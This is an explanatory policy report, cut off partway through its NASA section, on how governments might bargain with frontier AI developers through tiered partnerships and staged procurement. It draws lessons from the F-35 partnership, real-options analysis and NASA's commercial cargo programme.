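# Government leverage over frontier AI development through tiered partnerships and staged procurement

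## What governments want from AI developers and what they can offer or withhold

Frontier AI developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They fund the work mostly with private money from investors and customers. Governments care a great deal about these models because a model that writes commercial software can also help to break into computer networks or plan a military operation. But a government usually neither owns the developer nor financed the model, so it has to legislate, persuade or bargain if it wants the company to do something differently.

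To bargain with a developer, a government needs leverage, which is the ability to change what the developer does by giving or withholding something the developer values. How much leverage a government has depends on where the developer is based. A host government is the government of the country where a developer is based, which in most cases here is the United States. An allied government relies on developers based in a friendly country and has fewer ways to press them.

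Two designs recur in governments' dealings with makers of expensive technology. In a tiered partnership, each member's level determines how much it pays and what rights it receives. In staged procurement, the buyer purchases in steps and decides after each one whether to continue, change course or stop. Much of the experience with these designs comes from fighter aircraft, vaccines and spacecraft. Whether either would work on an AI company depends on what the government wants and what the company would lose by refusing.

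### What a government may seek

Most obviously, a government may want to use the best models, but access to any one model quickly loses value. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former technical employee of a frontier developer, estimates that a leading model is overtaken within a quarter. jhallard concedes that older, sturdier systems are good enough for some military work, but in cyberwarfare and strategic planning small advantages compound. An agency working in those areas wants a continuing right to the newest model, not just a single delivery.

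A government may want to know what an AI company is training and who its customers are, and to learn of a model's capabilities before its public release. It may want safety and security conditions, such as tests for dangerous capabilities or better protection of model weights, the numerical parameters of a trained model, which a thief could copy. It may also want a say in design, including which requests a model refuses, and a share of the gains through equity, taxes, or domestic data centres and jobs.

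These wants can conflict within one government, as when one ministry asks for stronger safeguards and another for fewer refusals. Some are also much harder for the developer to meet than others. Selling access is ordinary business, while briefing officials takes staff time and means giving up some secrecy. Requests about design can conflict with the company's values. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic refused to give the US government permission to use its Claude models for all lawful purposes, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

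### The forms of contract

A development contract pays for work on something that does not exist yet. The buyer covers costs or pays at agreed milestones, and accepts that the effort may fail. A production contract pays a set price for finished goods or services, such as aircraft, doses or months of access to a model. The buyer has more leverage over the design during development, when it is still open and changes cost little. By the time of production, the buyer may be offering far more money, but the supplier has fixed the design and may have other customers who like it as it is. With frontier AI, the government tends to arrive at this later stage, since private investors have already paid for the development.

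Several other terms recur in these deals.

- A public-private partnership is a longer arrangement in which a government and a company share the costs and risks of a project, and usually some of the decisions.
- An other transaction agreement is a US contract form for research and prototypes that lies outside most standard procurement rules. The parties can negotiate terms, for instance on intellectual property, that a standard contract would dictate.
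- A purchase option gives the holder a right, without a duty, to buy later on terms fixed now. An agency might pay $5 million today for the right to buy a service next year at today's price, and lose only the $5 million if it walks away.
- Reserved capacity is production, computing or service capacity that a supplier holds for a customer that has not yet ordered its use.
- Lock-in is a state in which leaving a supplier costs the customer more than accepting worse terms. If moving an agency's systems to a rival would cost $40 million, the present supplier can worsen its terms by almost that much before the agency has reason to go.

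An agency is locked in once it can no longer practically stop buying from a developer, though it may keep the legal right to stop long afterward.

### From ordinary purchase to nationalisation

The arrangements form a range, from buying a product like any other customer to owning the company that makes it.

| Arrangement | What the government gains | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary purchase | Use of a finished product on the seller's terms | Office software |
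| Development contract or partnership | Influence over a product still in design | Skunk Works, Lockheed's unit for secret aircraft |
| Standing oversight | Officials on site who see daily operations | Resident inspectors at US nuclear plants |
| Licensing | A veto over training, release or sale | US approval of new medicines |
| Minority stake or golden share | Votes, or a veto over major decisions | Golden shares in former state companies |
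| Control of management | Power over board and executive appointments | Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, US mortgage companies, 2008 |
| Majority ownership | Control of strategy, with private investors still present | General Motors, 2009 |
| Full acquisition | The whole company | Conrail, a US freight railway, 1976 |

AI governance researchers use the term "soft nationalization" for a gradual movement through the middle of this range. They expect the US government to add and combine measures as its security worries grow, until it has the control it wants, rather than take over the frontier developers all at once in a Manhattan Project for AI. Full ownership would remove the competition that many American policymakers credit for the country's lead. It would also be hard to carry out, since Google's AI work, for example, is spread throughout a company worth more than $1 trillion. Washington wants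 control over particular things, such as weapons, cyber operations and China's access to the technology, and it can get that control without owning the developers' commercial businesses.

The price of a frontier developer alone gives the argument some support. Anthropic would be worth about $1.02 trillion at the top of the range for its November 2026 stock market flotation, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). That is more than the annual US military budget, which *AI Governance through Markets* (Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) puts at $916 billion.

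The argument is weaker on motive. These obstacles would deter a government with ordinary worries, but a government that believed a private company was about to overturn the balance of power might overcome them. jhallard's essay assumes throughout that a sufficiently motivated state can change the law. It describes an escalation in which the state first demands an existing system on its own terms, then the newest model, then changes to how the model behaves, and finally control of the company. Soft nationalization is probably a better guide to the early demands than to the final outcome.

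### When a developer accepts a condition

Lower on the range, where the developer can still refuse, a simple rule describes the bargain. A developer accepts a condition when the condition costs less than the developer's profit on the order times the rise in the chance of getting the order. Write V for the value of the order, m for the profit margin, p₀ for the chance of winning without the condition and p₁ for the chance with it. The developer accepts a cost c if

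c < m × V × (p₁ − p₀)

For example, a $200 million order with a 30% margin would yield $60 million in profit. If compliance raised the developer's chance of winning the order from 25% to 75%, it would add $30 million in expected profit, so the developer would accept only if compliance cost less than that.

This assumes that the developer pays for compliance before it knows whether it has won, as it would with a new secure facility. If it pays only after winning, the limit in the same example rises to $40 million, because it spends nothing if it loses. A government can therefore get more compliance for the same spending by letting bidders promise now and comply after the award, but it then has to check that they do.

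The margin is the least certain number here. The rule uses the extra profit from one extra order, which can be healthy even in a company that loses money overall. Observer reports that Anthropic's operating margin was minus 3% in the third quarter of 2026, but that figure spreads research and training costs over all sales. The extra profit can also be close to zero. If computing capacity is short and serving an agency means turning away another customer, the developer gains only the difference in profit between the two. At a margin of 10%, the limit falls from $30 million to $10 million.

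How much accepting a condition raises a developer's chance of winning an order depends on the government's own conduct. A developer that expects the order whatever it does has no commercial reason to accept a costly condition. An agency faces this problem if it is locked in to one developer or has announced that only one model will do. The developer gains a reason to accept as soon as a rival meets the condition, and may also gain one if the agency is credibly willing to wait.

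A developer that meets a government's demands may lose money, time, customers or staff. Two weeks of extra testing adds salary costs and some delay. Changing how a model behaves for everyone may drive away customers, and a demand that staff find repugnant may drive away researchers. According to jhallard, losing researchers is worse than losing customers, because a few people's unwritten knowledge separates a leading developer from a middling one and rivals can hire those people freely.

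### The size of the orders

In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with several developers, including Anthropic, each worth up to $200 million over two years. That is an average of at most $100 million a year per developer.

The Business Times' *Anthropic targets US$1.4 trillion valuation in blockbuster IPO* gives Anthropic's revenue run rate as $81 billion at the end of October 2026, up from $65 billion at the end of July. The Pentagon's $100 million would be 0.12% of the October figure and 0.15% of the July one, and at the October rate Anthropic takes in the whole two-year ceiling in less than a day. A run rate is a projection. Anthropic annualizes the last 28 days of usage fees and one month of subscriptions, which makes a growing company look better than it should if growth stops. Actual revenue in the third quarter was nearly $17 billion, or $68 billion over a year, which again puts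 the Pentagon's share at about 0.15%.

Anthropic has much larger customers than the Pentagon. ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* reports that the five biggest accounted for about a quarter of its revenue from January to September. Observer puts revenue for those nine months at $33.2 billion, so the five paid an average of about $1.7 billion each, more than sixteen times what the Pentagon would pay in a full year. All of Anthropic's government contracts together bring in less than 1% of its annual revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*.

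At the same assumed margin of 30%, Anthropic earns $30 million in profit in about eleven hours, so a condition that cost it one day's sales would exceed the $30 million limit. A government would have to spend about $4 billion a year to supply even 5% of the company's October run rate.

Moreira Tomei and colleagues are more hopeful about procurement. They argue that the US military, as the world's largest single customer, shapes its suppliers through the standards it sets, and that foreign companies also meet those standards to sell to it. They propose that AI procurement could work somewhat like the US route for medical devices that resemble an approved one, with easier access to lucrative contracts for developers that meet set risk benchmarks. They cite the Apollo programme, in which NASA's demands for reliability raised standards across the aerospace industry.

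Apollo is a poor match for the present case, though, because NASA was the only customer for moon rockets. The size of a buyer's budget matters less than its share of the seller's income, and for Anthropic that share is tiny. Standards do have one advantage over a single order, because commercial customers may come to ask for the same certificate, so paying once to comply opens many sales. Moreira Tomei and colleagues also acknowledge that compliance can cost enough to keep suppliers out. Those suppliers will mostly be small companies, for which $100 million a year would be transformative and over which a purchaser would have had real influence.

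Purchase volume alone gives a government little leverage over a frontier developer. It may be enough to get a briefing, a secure installation or a modest set of tests, but the developer will not change its main product unless it expects far larger orders to follow.

### Leverage beyond the purchase

According to jhallard, money is the fastest lever a government can use but rarely the strongest, because talent, research speed and physical infrastructure limit frontier work more than money does. The stronger levers affect the developer's other business.

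One thing governments can withhold is market access through their contractors. In the US, a supply chain risk designation allows the government to exclude a supplier's products from its contracts and subcontracts, which can affect every company that sells to the state. Anthropic received one in 2026 and is contesting it in court. MLex's *Anthropic could lose billions from US government retaliation, company says* reports the company's claim that it could lose billions of dollars from what it calls government retaliation. This is a litigant's estimate, but the exposure is real. ITPro reports that 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through cloud providers, and big cloud companies are themselves government contractors. Barring contractors from all dealings with Anthropic would threaten nearly half its revenue, though an exclusion limited to what they deliver to the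 state would affect little of the revenue from cloud providers.

Suppose a measure threatens 5% of Anthropic's October run rate for a year, or about $4 billion in revenue. At a 30% margin, $1.2 billion of profit is at stake. If accepting a condition lowers the chance of the measure by half, then under the bargaining rule the company should be willing to pay up to about $600 million, twenty times the limit for the Pentagon order.

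Export licences give governments even more direct leverage. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed worldwide export restrictions on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company switched them off for all customers to be sure of complying, Mint reports. The department later lifted the restrictions, but it had stopped sales of the company's best products without being a customer for them. The cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that such orders could have a "chilling effect" on research and make OpenAI hesitate before its next release. A government that wants caution may welcome this, but unpredictable orders make developers afraid to release models in general and give them little information about which safeguards would satisfy the state.

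Developers also need land, permits, chips, electricity and water, and public authorities influence access to all of them. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* explains that delays hurt Anthropic because its revenue varies with use, while much of its infrastructure bill is fixed. Observer reports that the company has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. A government can offer more by speeding up a grid connection than by awarding a $200 million contract. Governments also have harsher options. Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, relaying Politico, lists investigations, selective enforcement and visa decisions affecting employees among the risks Anthropic describes to investors.

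Governments can offer AI developers help that is hard to get elsewhere. Intelligence agencies can warn a developer about foreign hackers and help it vet staff and protect model weights. The state can also cover risks that private insurers will not. Nolan reports Anthropic's warning that the entire insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A government indemnity could therefore be worth more to a developer than any purchase the government is likely to make.

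Legal compulsion is the last resort. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, lets the US government put its orders ahead of a company's other work. jhallard recounts that the Pentagon threatened in February 2026 to use it against Anthropic. Congress wrote the act with goods like steel and ships in mind, and it is unclear whether it can force a company to make a product that does not exist, such as a model retrained to drop its refusals.

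Most of these levers are better at stopping a developer than at improving what it makes. A state can block a company's release or cut off its power supply, but it cannot force researchers to do their best work. In jhallard's scenario, coercion drives out senior staff, frightens investors and leaves the government in control of a company that has fallen behind. The financial part has not come true so far. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, three months after the Pentagon dispute became public, and its revenue has kept growing. But nobody has yet forced the company to retrain a model against its will, which is what triggers the departures in the scenario.

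An allied government has few of these powers. It cannot use US export law or the Defense Production Act, and its permits matter only to companies that want to build on its territory. It can offer sites and electricity, set rules for sales within its borders, and buy from developers, alone or with other governments.

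## Levels of partnership in the Joint Strike Fighter programme

Eight allied governments helped pay for the design of the F-35, an American stealth fighter, through the Joint Strike Fighter programme. The US Department of Defense ran the programme and Lockheed Martin built the aircraft. Each ally joined at one of three levels. A higher level cost more, but it let the ally place more of its own staff in the programme and gave it wider rights to use the programme's data and a better place in the queue for aircraft.

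The allies joined the programme one phase at a time. Bolkcom's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF) Program* (2006) recounts that the Pentagon picked Boeing and Lockheed Martin in November 1996 to demonstrate competing designs. Lockheed Martin won the development contract in October 2001. The Pentagon expected development to take about ten years and cost about $33 billion. Joining one phase did not entitle an ally to join the next, so every government had to negotiate again when production approached.

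### What each level cost and brought

The Pentagon first set target prices of about $2.5 billion for Level I, $1.25 billion for Level II and $250 million to $500 million for Level III, but no ally paid them. Britain signed first. It could not fund its target and settled on $2.056 billion, and the US obtained concessions on the disposal and resale of equipment. The Pentagon then lowered its targets for the other allies. The figures below come from *Joint Strike Fighter Acquisition* (2003), a review by the GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress.

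| Country | Level | Contribution ($ million) | Staff in programme office | Permitted use of programme data | Aircraft expected in 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | I | 2,056 | 10 | Any version of the F-35 | 150 |
| Italy | II | 1,028 | 5 | Conventional and short take-off versions | 131 |
| Netherlands | II | 800 | 3 | Conventional version and the older F-16 | 85 |
| Turkey | III | 175 | 1 | Work within the development phase | 100 |
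| Australia | III | 150 | 1 | Work within the development phase | 100 |
| Canada | III | 150 | 1 | Work within the development phase | 60 |
| Denmark | III | 125 | 1 | Work within the development phase | 48 |
| Norway | III | 125 | 1 | Work within the development phase | 48 |

Some of the partners' contributions were in kind. Denmark's, for example, included the use of an F-16 and NATO equipment in tests, valued at $15 million. The US covered about 86% of the development cost and planned to buy 2,443 aircraft.

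Allied staff worked in the programme office in Virginia. Britain had ten, including the deputy director of the systems engineering team, and its senior representative reported directly to the programme manager. The Italian and Dutch representatives reported one level lower, to the international director. A Level III country had one official, who represented its government and also sat on the communications and intelligence systems team.

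Britain had a say in what the aircraft would be. It took part in trade-offs between performance and cost, got British military needs into the requirements document, and was involved in the final choice of Lockheed Martin. Level III countries had no direct vote on requirements. Any partner could still have the aircraft adapted for its own use, such as to carry a national missile, if it paid the whole cost.

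A country's level had less effect on which documents its staff could read. Partner staff at every level could open most of the same database of unclassified programme information. Some of it was restricted to Americans and some to members of particular teams, so a country with ten people on teams saw more than a country with one. The level had more effect on how a government could use the data afterwards. Britain could use it to design, manufacture and support any version of the F-35 in future, while Canada could use it only for its work in the development phase.

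Governments that buy American weapons normally pay a share of past research costs in the price. The US waived this charge for Level I and II partners and promised to consider waiving it for Level III partners. All partners could also expect a share of the levies on sales to countries outside the programme, and all would receive aircraft before those countries did.

Below the three levels, Israel and Singapore each planned to pay about $50 million as "security cooperation participants". They would receive progress updates, studies of how the aircraft might meet their needs, and the chance to request a version of it, but no staff posts or data rights.

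### Competing for the work

In many earlier joint programmes, a country that paid a tenth of the cost received about a tenth of the work. The Pentagon had seen such guarantees raise costs, as in the European production of the F-16, and dropped the guarantees for the F-35, so companies in partner countries had to compete for subcontracts. A country's entry fee bought its companies a chance to bid and advance notice of upcoming subcontracts.

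In practice Lockheed Martin did not strictly follow the rule. It signed agreements with some partner governments and suppliers that listed the contracts their companies could bid for and what these might be worth. In at least one case it promised a foreign company a fixed package of work that met a large part of what the company's country expected in return for its money. Pentagon officials told GAO that the agreements were necessary for political support in certain countries, but said they did not know exactly what was in them. Most partners could leave the development phase if their industry did badly, and a partner that left might not buy the aircraft either.

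The Pentagon could also influence Lockheed Martin through the company's profit. The development contract guaranteed no fee, but the programme office could award one of up to nearly $2.5 billion, or 15% of the contract's value, based on its own judgement of the company's work. For the six months to April 2003, one of its criteria was access for partner companies. GAO noted, though, that the office had not evaluated whether this led to real competition.

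### The production agreement

Between November 2006 and February 2007, all eight allies signed a second agreement with the US, covering production, support and later upgrades. The Netherlands signed first. Canada, Britain and Australia followed in December, according to the Pentagon news service report *Canada, Australia, U.K. Sign Joint Strike Fighter Agreements* (Garamone, 2006). Denmark signed last, as Lockheed Martin announced in *Denmark Joins F-35 Program's Next Phase, Completes JSF Partner Participation* (2007).

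Signing committed a country to decades of shared costs, such as tooling and upgrades. Canada expected to pay more than C$500 million over 44 years, according to Defense Industry Daily's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter*. A country's share of these costs depended on how many aircraft it planned to buy, whereas its level in the development phase had depended on the fee it negotiated.

The agreement did not require any partner to buy aircraft. Under clause 3.2.1.1.1, which appears in a Canadian parliamentary record on openparliament.ca, purchases remained subject to each country's laws and its own procurement decision. Before the signings, the aviation journalist Graham Warwick reported that the eight allies had said they intended to buy 710 aircraft. They attached estimates for each country to the agreement and could revise them, as they did in the JSF Executive Steering Board's *Decision Memorandum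 # 5* (2008).

A partner that wanted aircraft sent the programme office a request listing quantities and any special terms. The office combined the requests and negotiated with the manufacturers on the partners' behalf. Under the contracting rules, reproduced in Law Insider's *Common use of CONTRACTING PROVISIONS Clause in Contracts*, each partner had ten working days to approve the amount it would owe before the contract was signed. A partner that did not respond in time could be treated as having withdrawn. After the contract was awarded, a partner could still cancel its part if it paid the resulting extra costs.

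If the factories could not meet every request, partners that had paid more towards development came first, unless the steering board decided otherwise. All partners came ahead of outside buyers. Ordering more aircraft did not improve a country's rank, so in a shortage Turkey would have ranked below the Netherlands despite its larger order.

Clause 7.6, quoted in another record on openparliament.ca, also barred the partners from requiring work for their own industries in return for taking part, which is a common demand in arms deals. A government could refuse to buy, but it could not formally make its order conditional on jobs.

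### Britain's dispute over technology

Britain had paid about 45% of the allies' contribution to the programme, yet in 2006 it feared that the US would withhold technology it needed. According to Aviation International News' *JSF Partners Craft Technology MOU* (2006), the concern was over stealth and avionics technology, without which other countries could not maintain or modify the F-35 in service. Britain wanted to operate and upgrade its aircraft without asking the US government each time. In March 2006 its procurement minister, Paul Drayson, told US senators that Britain would not buy the F-35 without that ability.

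Britain's Level I status had not settled the matter because American secrecy rules applied at every level. The US had promised partners an aircraft as close to its own as its disclosure policy allowed, and that policy could change or be read narrowly. The programme had a general export licence to speed up routine sharing, but the licence excluded classified information and some sensitive technology in the areas that worried Britain, such as stealth, radar and propulsion.

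Britain's threat to leave the programme was serious because Britain was the largest foreign customer, but leaving would also have hurt Britain. The Royal Navy planned new aircraft carriers around the F-35, and no other modern Western fighter could do the same job from a ship without catapults. British officials had already told GAO that late aircraft could leave the carrier unable to support its missions. British industry was tied to the programme too. BAE Systems worked alongside Lockheed Martin, and Rolls-Royce was a major subcontractor on the engines.

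Britain signed the production agreement in December 2006, after talks that reached the president and prime minister. Air & Space Forces Magazine noted that Britain signed despite that year's quarrels over technical cooperation. Britain had obtained assurances about operating the aircraft, but not full control of it. In 2009 an American programme official said that no partner, including Britain, would receive the software's source code.

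### Canada's long wait

Canadian organisations won work from the programme long before Canada ordered any aircraft. Defense Industry Daily reports that by December 2006 Canadian companies, universities and research institutions had won 154 contracts worth about US$135 million, compared with Canada's US$150 million contribution to development. Canada had not committed to replacing its old fighters with F-35s. It announced a purchase in 2010, abandoned the plan two years later, and agreed to buy 88 aircraft only in January 2023, after a competition. It kept up its partner payments throughout.

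Membership limited how Canada could run the competition. Canada normally requires foreign arms suppliers to place work with Canadian companies, but the production agreement forbade such requirements. In 2019 the US warned that the F-35 could not compete on those terms, and Canada loosened them. Canada remained free to choose another aircraft, but it could not keep its usual conditions if it wanted the F-35 to compete.

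The order has been under review since March 2025, when Prime Minister Mark Carney reopened it during a trade dispute with the US. CityNews' *Canada receives its first F-35 jets from U.S* (2026) reports that the review is a year overdue. The government has committed to at least 16 jets and received the first two in October 2026, at a training base in Arizona. It has also begun paying for 14 more, according to Western Standard's *Royal Canadian Air Force paper puts F-35 at centre of future fleet*, which cites CBC News. That leaves 58 jets it has not started paying for.

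Much of the dispute is about cost. El Español's *Canadá recibe sus primeros F-35 de Lockheed Martin* (2026) reports that the estimated cost of the purchase has risen from C$19.0 billion to C$27.7 billion, plus at least C$5.5 billion for infrastructure and weapons. The main alternative is the Gripen, made by the Swedish company Saab, which offers to build or assemble some of the aircraft in Canada if it receives an order for at least 40. A mixed fleet would need two supply chains and two training systems, and Canada would still depend on Washington because the Gripen's engine is American and subject to US export controls.

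Canada is still preparing for the F-35 while it reviews the purchase. Cosh (2026), in *David McGuinty Announces $4 Billion For F-35 Transition Project*, reported new funding for the transition when Canada had committed to only 16 jets. Later that month, Defence Minister David McGuinty said the government would take all the time it needed for the review, according to CityNews' *Canada still reviewing F-35 purchase after RCAF received its first jets* (2026).

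American pressure has grown as well. According to Berliner Zeitung's *Streit um 88 F-35* (2026), the Pentagon said publicly in November 2026 that Canada was not a credible partner in defending North America, and warned that adding Gripens would worsen the Canadian military's staff shortage. The article also reports that Ottawa had still not set a date for a decision.

For many years Canada benefited from delaying its purchase, because it kept the option to buy while its companies earned money from the programme. It can still legally decline most of the order, but doing so is much less attractive than it was in 2006. Its current fighters entered service in 1982, and every pilot it trains and hangar it builds for the F-35 makes the Gripen a more expensive choice.

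### Turkey's removal

Turkey's payments gave it little protection against a political break. It had contributed more than any other Level III country and expected to buy 100 aircraft. In January 2007, the U.S. Department of Defense (2007) announced that Turkey had signed the production agreement. Turkish industry could then compete for up to $10 billion of work over 30 years, according to Lockheed Martin's *Turkey Joins F-35 Program's Production and Sustainment Phase* (2006), a release that carries the wrong year. Turkish companies later made about 900 parts for the aircraft.

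In July 2019 Turkey received S-400 air defence missiles from Russia. In response, the US removed Turkey from the programme, arguing that Russia could use the system to learn how to detect the F-35. Turkish pilots had to stop training in Arizona, where the US kept the jets Turkey had already bought.

Turkey could impose some cost in return because its companies were part of the supply chain. The Pentagon estimated that moving their work elsewhere would cost $500 million to $600 million, and it let some Turkish production continue while it found replacements. This delayed Turkey's full exit from the programme but did not prevent it. The Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Lightning II* (2024) counted only seven cost-sharing partners by December 2024.

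The US judged the danger, decided the penalty and held the aircraft. That is uncomfortable for the other partners, even if they think it reasonable to exclude a partner that buys a Russian system that could be used to study a secret aircraft.

### Cost and delay for everyone

The estimated cost of developing the Joint Strike Fighter rose from $21.2 billion in 1996 to $33.1 billion in 2003. Under the development agreements, partners did not have to pay any of the increase, because the Pentagon had directed the changes that caused it. By 2012 the Pentagon's estimate was $55.2 billion. If the partners' contributions stayed fixed, their share of development costs would have fallen from about 14% to 8%.

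The US could press a partner that refused a fair share of a cost increase by cutting its income from levies, denying a Level III country the waiver of research costs, or, in the worst case, keeping the partner out of the next phase. But the Pentagon could not count on partners to pay more. They had told GAO that they worried about the American habit of adding requirements, and some would have needed parliamentary approval for further spending.

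Partners had no such protection from a higher price per aircraft. Italy cut its planned fleet from 131 to 90 in 2012, and the Netherlands cut its own from 85 to 37 the next year, though both later added aircraft. Such cuts can raise the price for the remaining buyers, because the fixed costs are spread over fewer aircraft.

Partners at every level also faced delays. The Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF) Program* (2022) describes the programme as over its original budget and behind schedule. In 2003 most partners expected aircraft from about 2012 to 2015, but the first Danish F-35s reached Denmark only in 2023. The US approved full-rate production in 2024. Availability remains poor. Berliner Zeitung relays a GAO finding that in 2025 only 44% of the American fleet could perform at least one mission, and 25% could perform all of them. Allied officials in the programme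 office could learn of such problems early but could not make the Pentagon fix them.

### Payment or purchases?

Formal rights in the programme plainly followed payment rather than expected orders. Britain led the allies in both, so its influence could have come from either. By contrast, Turkey expected to buy 15 more aircraft than the Netherlands, but the Netherlands paid more than four times as much and received three staff posts to Turkey's one, wider data rights and an earlier place in the queue. The five Level III countries together expected to buy almost half of the allied aircraft but paid about 16% of the allied contribution.

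Expected purchases seem to have mattered more when an ally wanted something outside the formal agreement. Lockheed Martin made promises about work because it wanted foreign sales, and Britain threatened not to buy the aircraft if it didn't get the technology it demanded. Neither episode proves that the order was decisive, since Britain was also a close military ally whose companies were deeply involved in the aircraft.

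Israel fits neither explanation well. It joined below the three levels and had no vote on requirements, but it later obtained permission to fit its own electronic warfare systems, a freedom that most full partners lack. It was not among the largest buyers either. Its security relationship with Washington and the strength of its own defence industry probably explain this permission better than its fee or the size of its order.

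Governments outside the partnership could also eventually buy the aircraft. According to the Congressional Research Service, 12 of the 19 foreign governments that had agreed to buy it by December 2024 had not shared the cost of development. Waiting was a reasonable strategy for a government that wanted only jets. It avoided years of payments and early technical problems, but gave up the partners' delivery priority and their influence over the design.

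Unlike the F-35's tiered partners, Britain, Italy and Japan are equal partners in the Global Combat Air Programme, launched in 2022 to develop their next fighter. They run the project through a joint organisation established by treaty. BAE Systems, Italy's Leonardo and a Japanese company each own a third of the business that will design the aircraft. No government can rank or remove another by itself, and Britain and Japan have stressed their freedom to modify what they buy. However, the three governments must agree on requirements and exports, and each carries far more of the cost than any F-35 ally did. The aircraft is due in 2035, so nobody yet knows whether the equal partnership will survive a serious overrun.

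### What would carry over to an AI programme

The analogy between the F-35's partnership levels and AI is weakest on the supplier's side. Lockheed Martin needed the US government to pay for the aircraft and permit its sale abroad, and the Pentagon decided the company's entire fee on the development contract. Frontier AI developers already have private funding and commercial customers. Britain's entire contribution, which was enough for the top level of the F-35 programme, equals about nine days of Anthropic's revenue at its October 2026 rate, or just over two weeks after adjusting for inflation. A group of allies would have to finance a separate model, or offer a developer something scarcer than money, to get similar treatment.

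Early entry is still worth copying, since Britain influenced the F-35 by joining before the US had settled the requirements. For an AI model, the comparable period comes before training, when a developer can still change the data, the languages it prioritises and its plans for security and testing. A partner's rights would also need to continue from one model to the next, because a leading model is soon overtaken, whereas a fighter may serve for forty years.

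Even without votes, a few technically able officials inside the programme could see test results, delays and security problems before they became public, and could warn their government before it committed more money. They would need access to the relevant teams, not just general documents. An AI developer, or its host government, would probably restrict access to model weights and training methods, much as the US restricted access to stealth technology. Allies should settle those limits before they pay. Britain was still arguing over access to the fighter's technology after it had committed $2 billion and planned its carriers around the aircraft.

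Ranking access is more complicated for AI than for aircraft, because each jet can go to only one air force, while many countries can use the same model at once if there is enough computing capacity. A country's place in the queue would therefore matter mainly during shortages, or for using a new model before its general release. Ranking countries by their early contributions would reward governments that took the initial risk, but later members would have little reason to pay unless some places near the front remained for sale.

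Dependence on the lead state could be a bigger problem for partners in an AI programme than it is for F-35 partners. Canada's former foreign minister Lloyd Axworthy has warned that Washington controls the aircraft's software, CityNews reports. An F-35 without updates can fly until it needs parts or its data on enemy defences becomes too old. Access to a model on a developer's servers can end at once, as it did for Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under the US export restrictions of June 2026. A copy of the weights in an ally's own data centre would keep running, but it would fall behind without new versions, and the lead state might never license its export. Members would need to agree at the start on what a suspended partner may keep using, for how long, and whether it gets any money back.

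## Paying in stages and keeping the right not to buy

Partner countries could help pay for the F-35's development without promising to buy the aircraft, and Canada did so for years. Staged procurement gives any buyer a similar freedom, because each payment buys both some progress and a test result to inform the next decision.

Before work starts, the two sides need to agree on what the supplier must demonstrate in each test, by what date, who will judge it, and how much money the supplier gets for passing. If a milestone requires only "satisfactory progress", officials who want the programme to survive can always find the progress satisfactory. The government should also hold back a good part of the money until after the hardest test, because a supplier that has already received nearly everything loses little by failing it.

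### What the right to decline is worth

Suppose a product will cost a government $20 million to develop and $80 million to buy, and is equally likely to prove worth $150 million or $40 million to the government. If the government commits to both payments now, it spends $100 million on something worth $95 million on average, an expected loss of $5 million.

Now suppose the government pays the 20 for development and gets a purchase option at 80 in return. The value of this arrangement is

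value = −c + E[max(v − K, 0)]

Here c is the payment made now, K is the purchase price fixed in advance, and v is what the product turns out to be worth. E stands for the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. The "max" is there because the government buys when v is above K and otherwise walks away with nothing. (For payments years apart, later sums should also be discounted.) In the example:

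−20 + ½ × (150 − 80) + ½ × 0 = +15

The entire improvement of 20 comes from being able to decline the purchase in the bad outcome, when a committed government would lose 40 on it and a government holding an option loses nothing more. The option is worth more when the product's value is more uncertain. If the product might be worth either 190 or nothing, committing still loses 5 on average, but the option is worth 35.

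Lock-in can wipe out this gain. Suppose the agency has retrained its staff and dismantled its old system, so that leaving the supplier would cost 50. Buying the bad product loses only 40, so the government buys it, and the expected value returns to −5. Smaller leaving costs also reduce the gain. If leaving cost 20, the government would still decline the bad product, but the arrangement would be worth only 5. Once leaving costs 40 or more, the right not to buy adds no value.

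The gain also disappears if the price isn't fixed in advance. Suppose the product the government helped pay for turns out to be good, and other customers bid 120 for it. The government has to match them and gains 30 instead of 70, so the expected value is −20 + ½ × 30, which is again −5. It avoids an expected loss only if it can buy the good product for 110 or less.

The example so far assumes that testing reveals exactly how good the product is. If the test is wrong one time in five, the government sometimes buys the bad product and sometimes turns down the good one, and the value of the arrangement falls from 15 to 4. The government should expect to lose money if the test is less than about 73% accurate. Testing earlier raises the value. If the government could identify the bad product after spending 5 of the 20 budgeted for development, it would save the other 15 half the time, and the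 arrangement would be worth 22.5 instead of 15.

Economists call rights like these real options because they concern real projects rather than shares. Dixit and Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) is the standard account of why it can be worth waiting before making an irreversible investment. Ceylan and Ford (2002) applied the idea to public acquisition in a study of the National Ignition Facility, a giant American laser. Angelis, Ford and Dillard applied it to the Javelin anti-tank missile, for which the US Army funded three competing guidance technologies before choosing one. They concluded that the Army paid less for these options than they were worth.

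Weapons have no market value to the army that uses them, so Angelis and colleagues had to use measures of effectiveness. A general weakness of the method is that officials estimate v themselves. If they raise the value of the bad product from 40 to 85, the formula will yield a decision to buy it.

### NASA's commercial cargo programme

In 2005 NASA was planning to retire the Space Shuttle in 2010 and needed another way to supply the International Space Station. Its administrator, Michael Griffin, set aside $500 million over five years to help private companies develop cargo spacecraft. According to GAO's *NASA* (2009), a review of the programme, NASA planned to have companies develop and demonstrate their vehicles first, and then to buy deliveries under separate contracts.

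NASA used other transaction agreements for the first step, under authority from its 1958 founding act. The companies kept their vehicles and most of their intellectual property. They proposed their own milestones, with a fixed payment for each, and covered any cost overruns themselves. NASA paid only after agreeing that the company had met the milestone.

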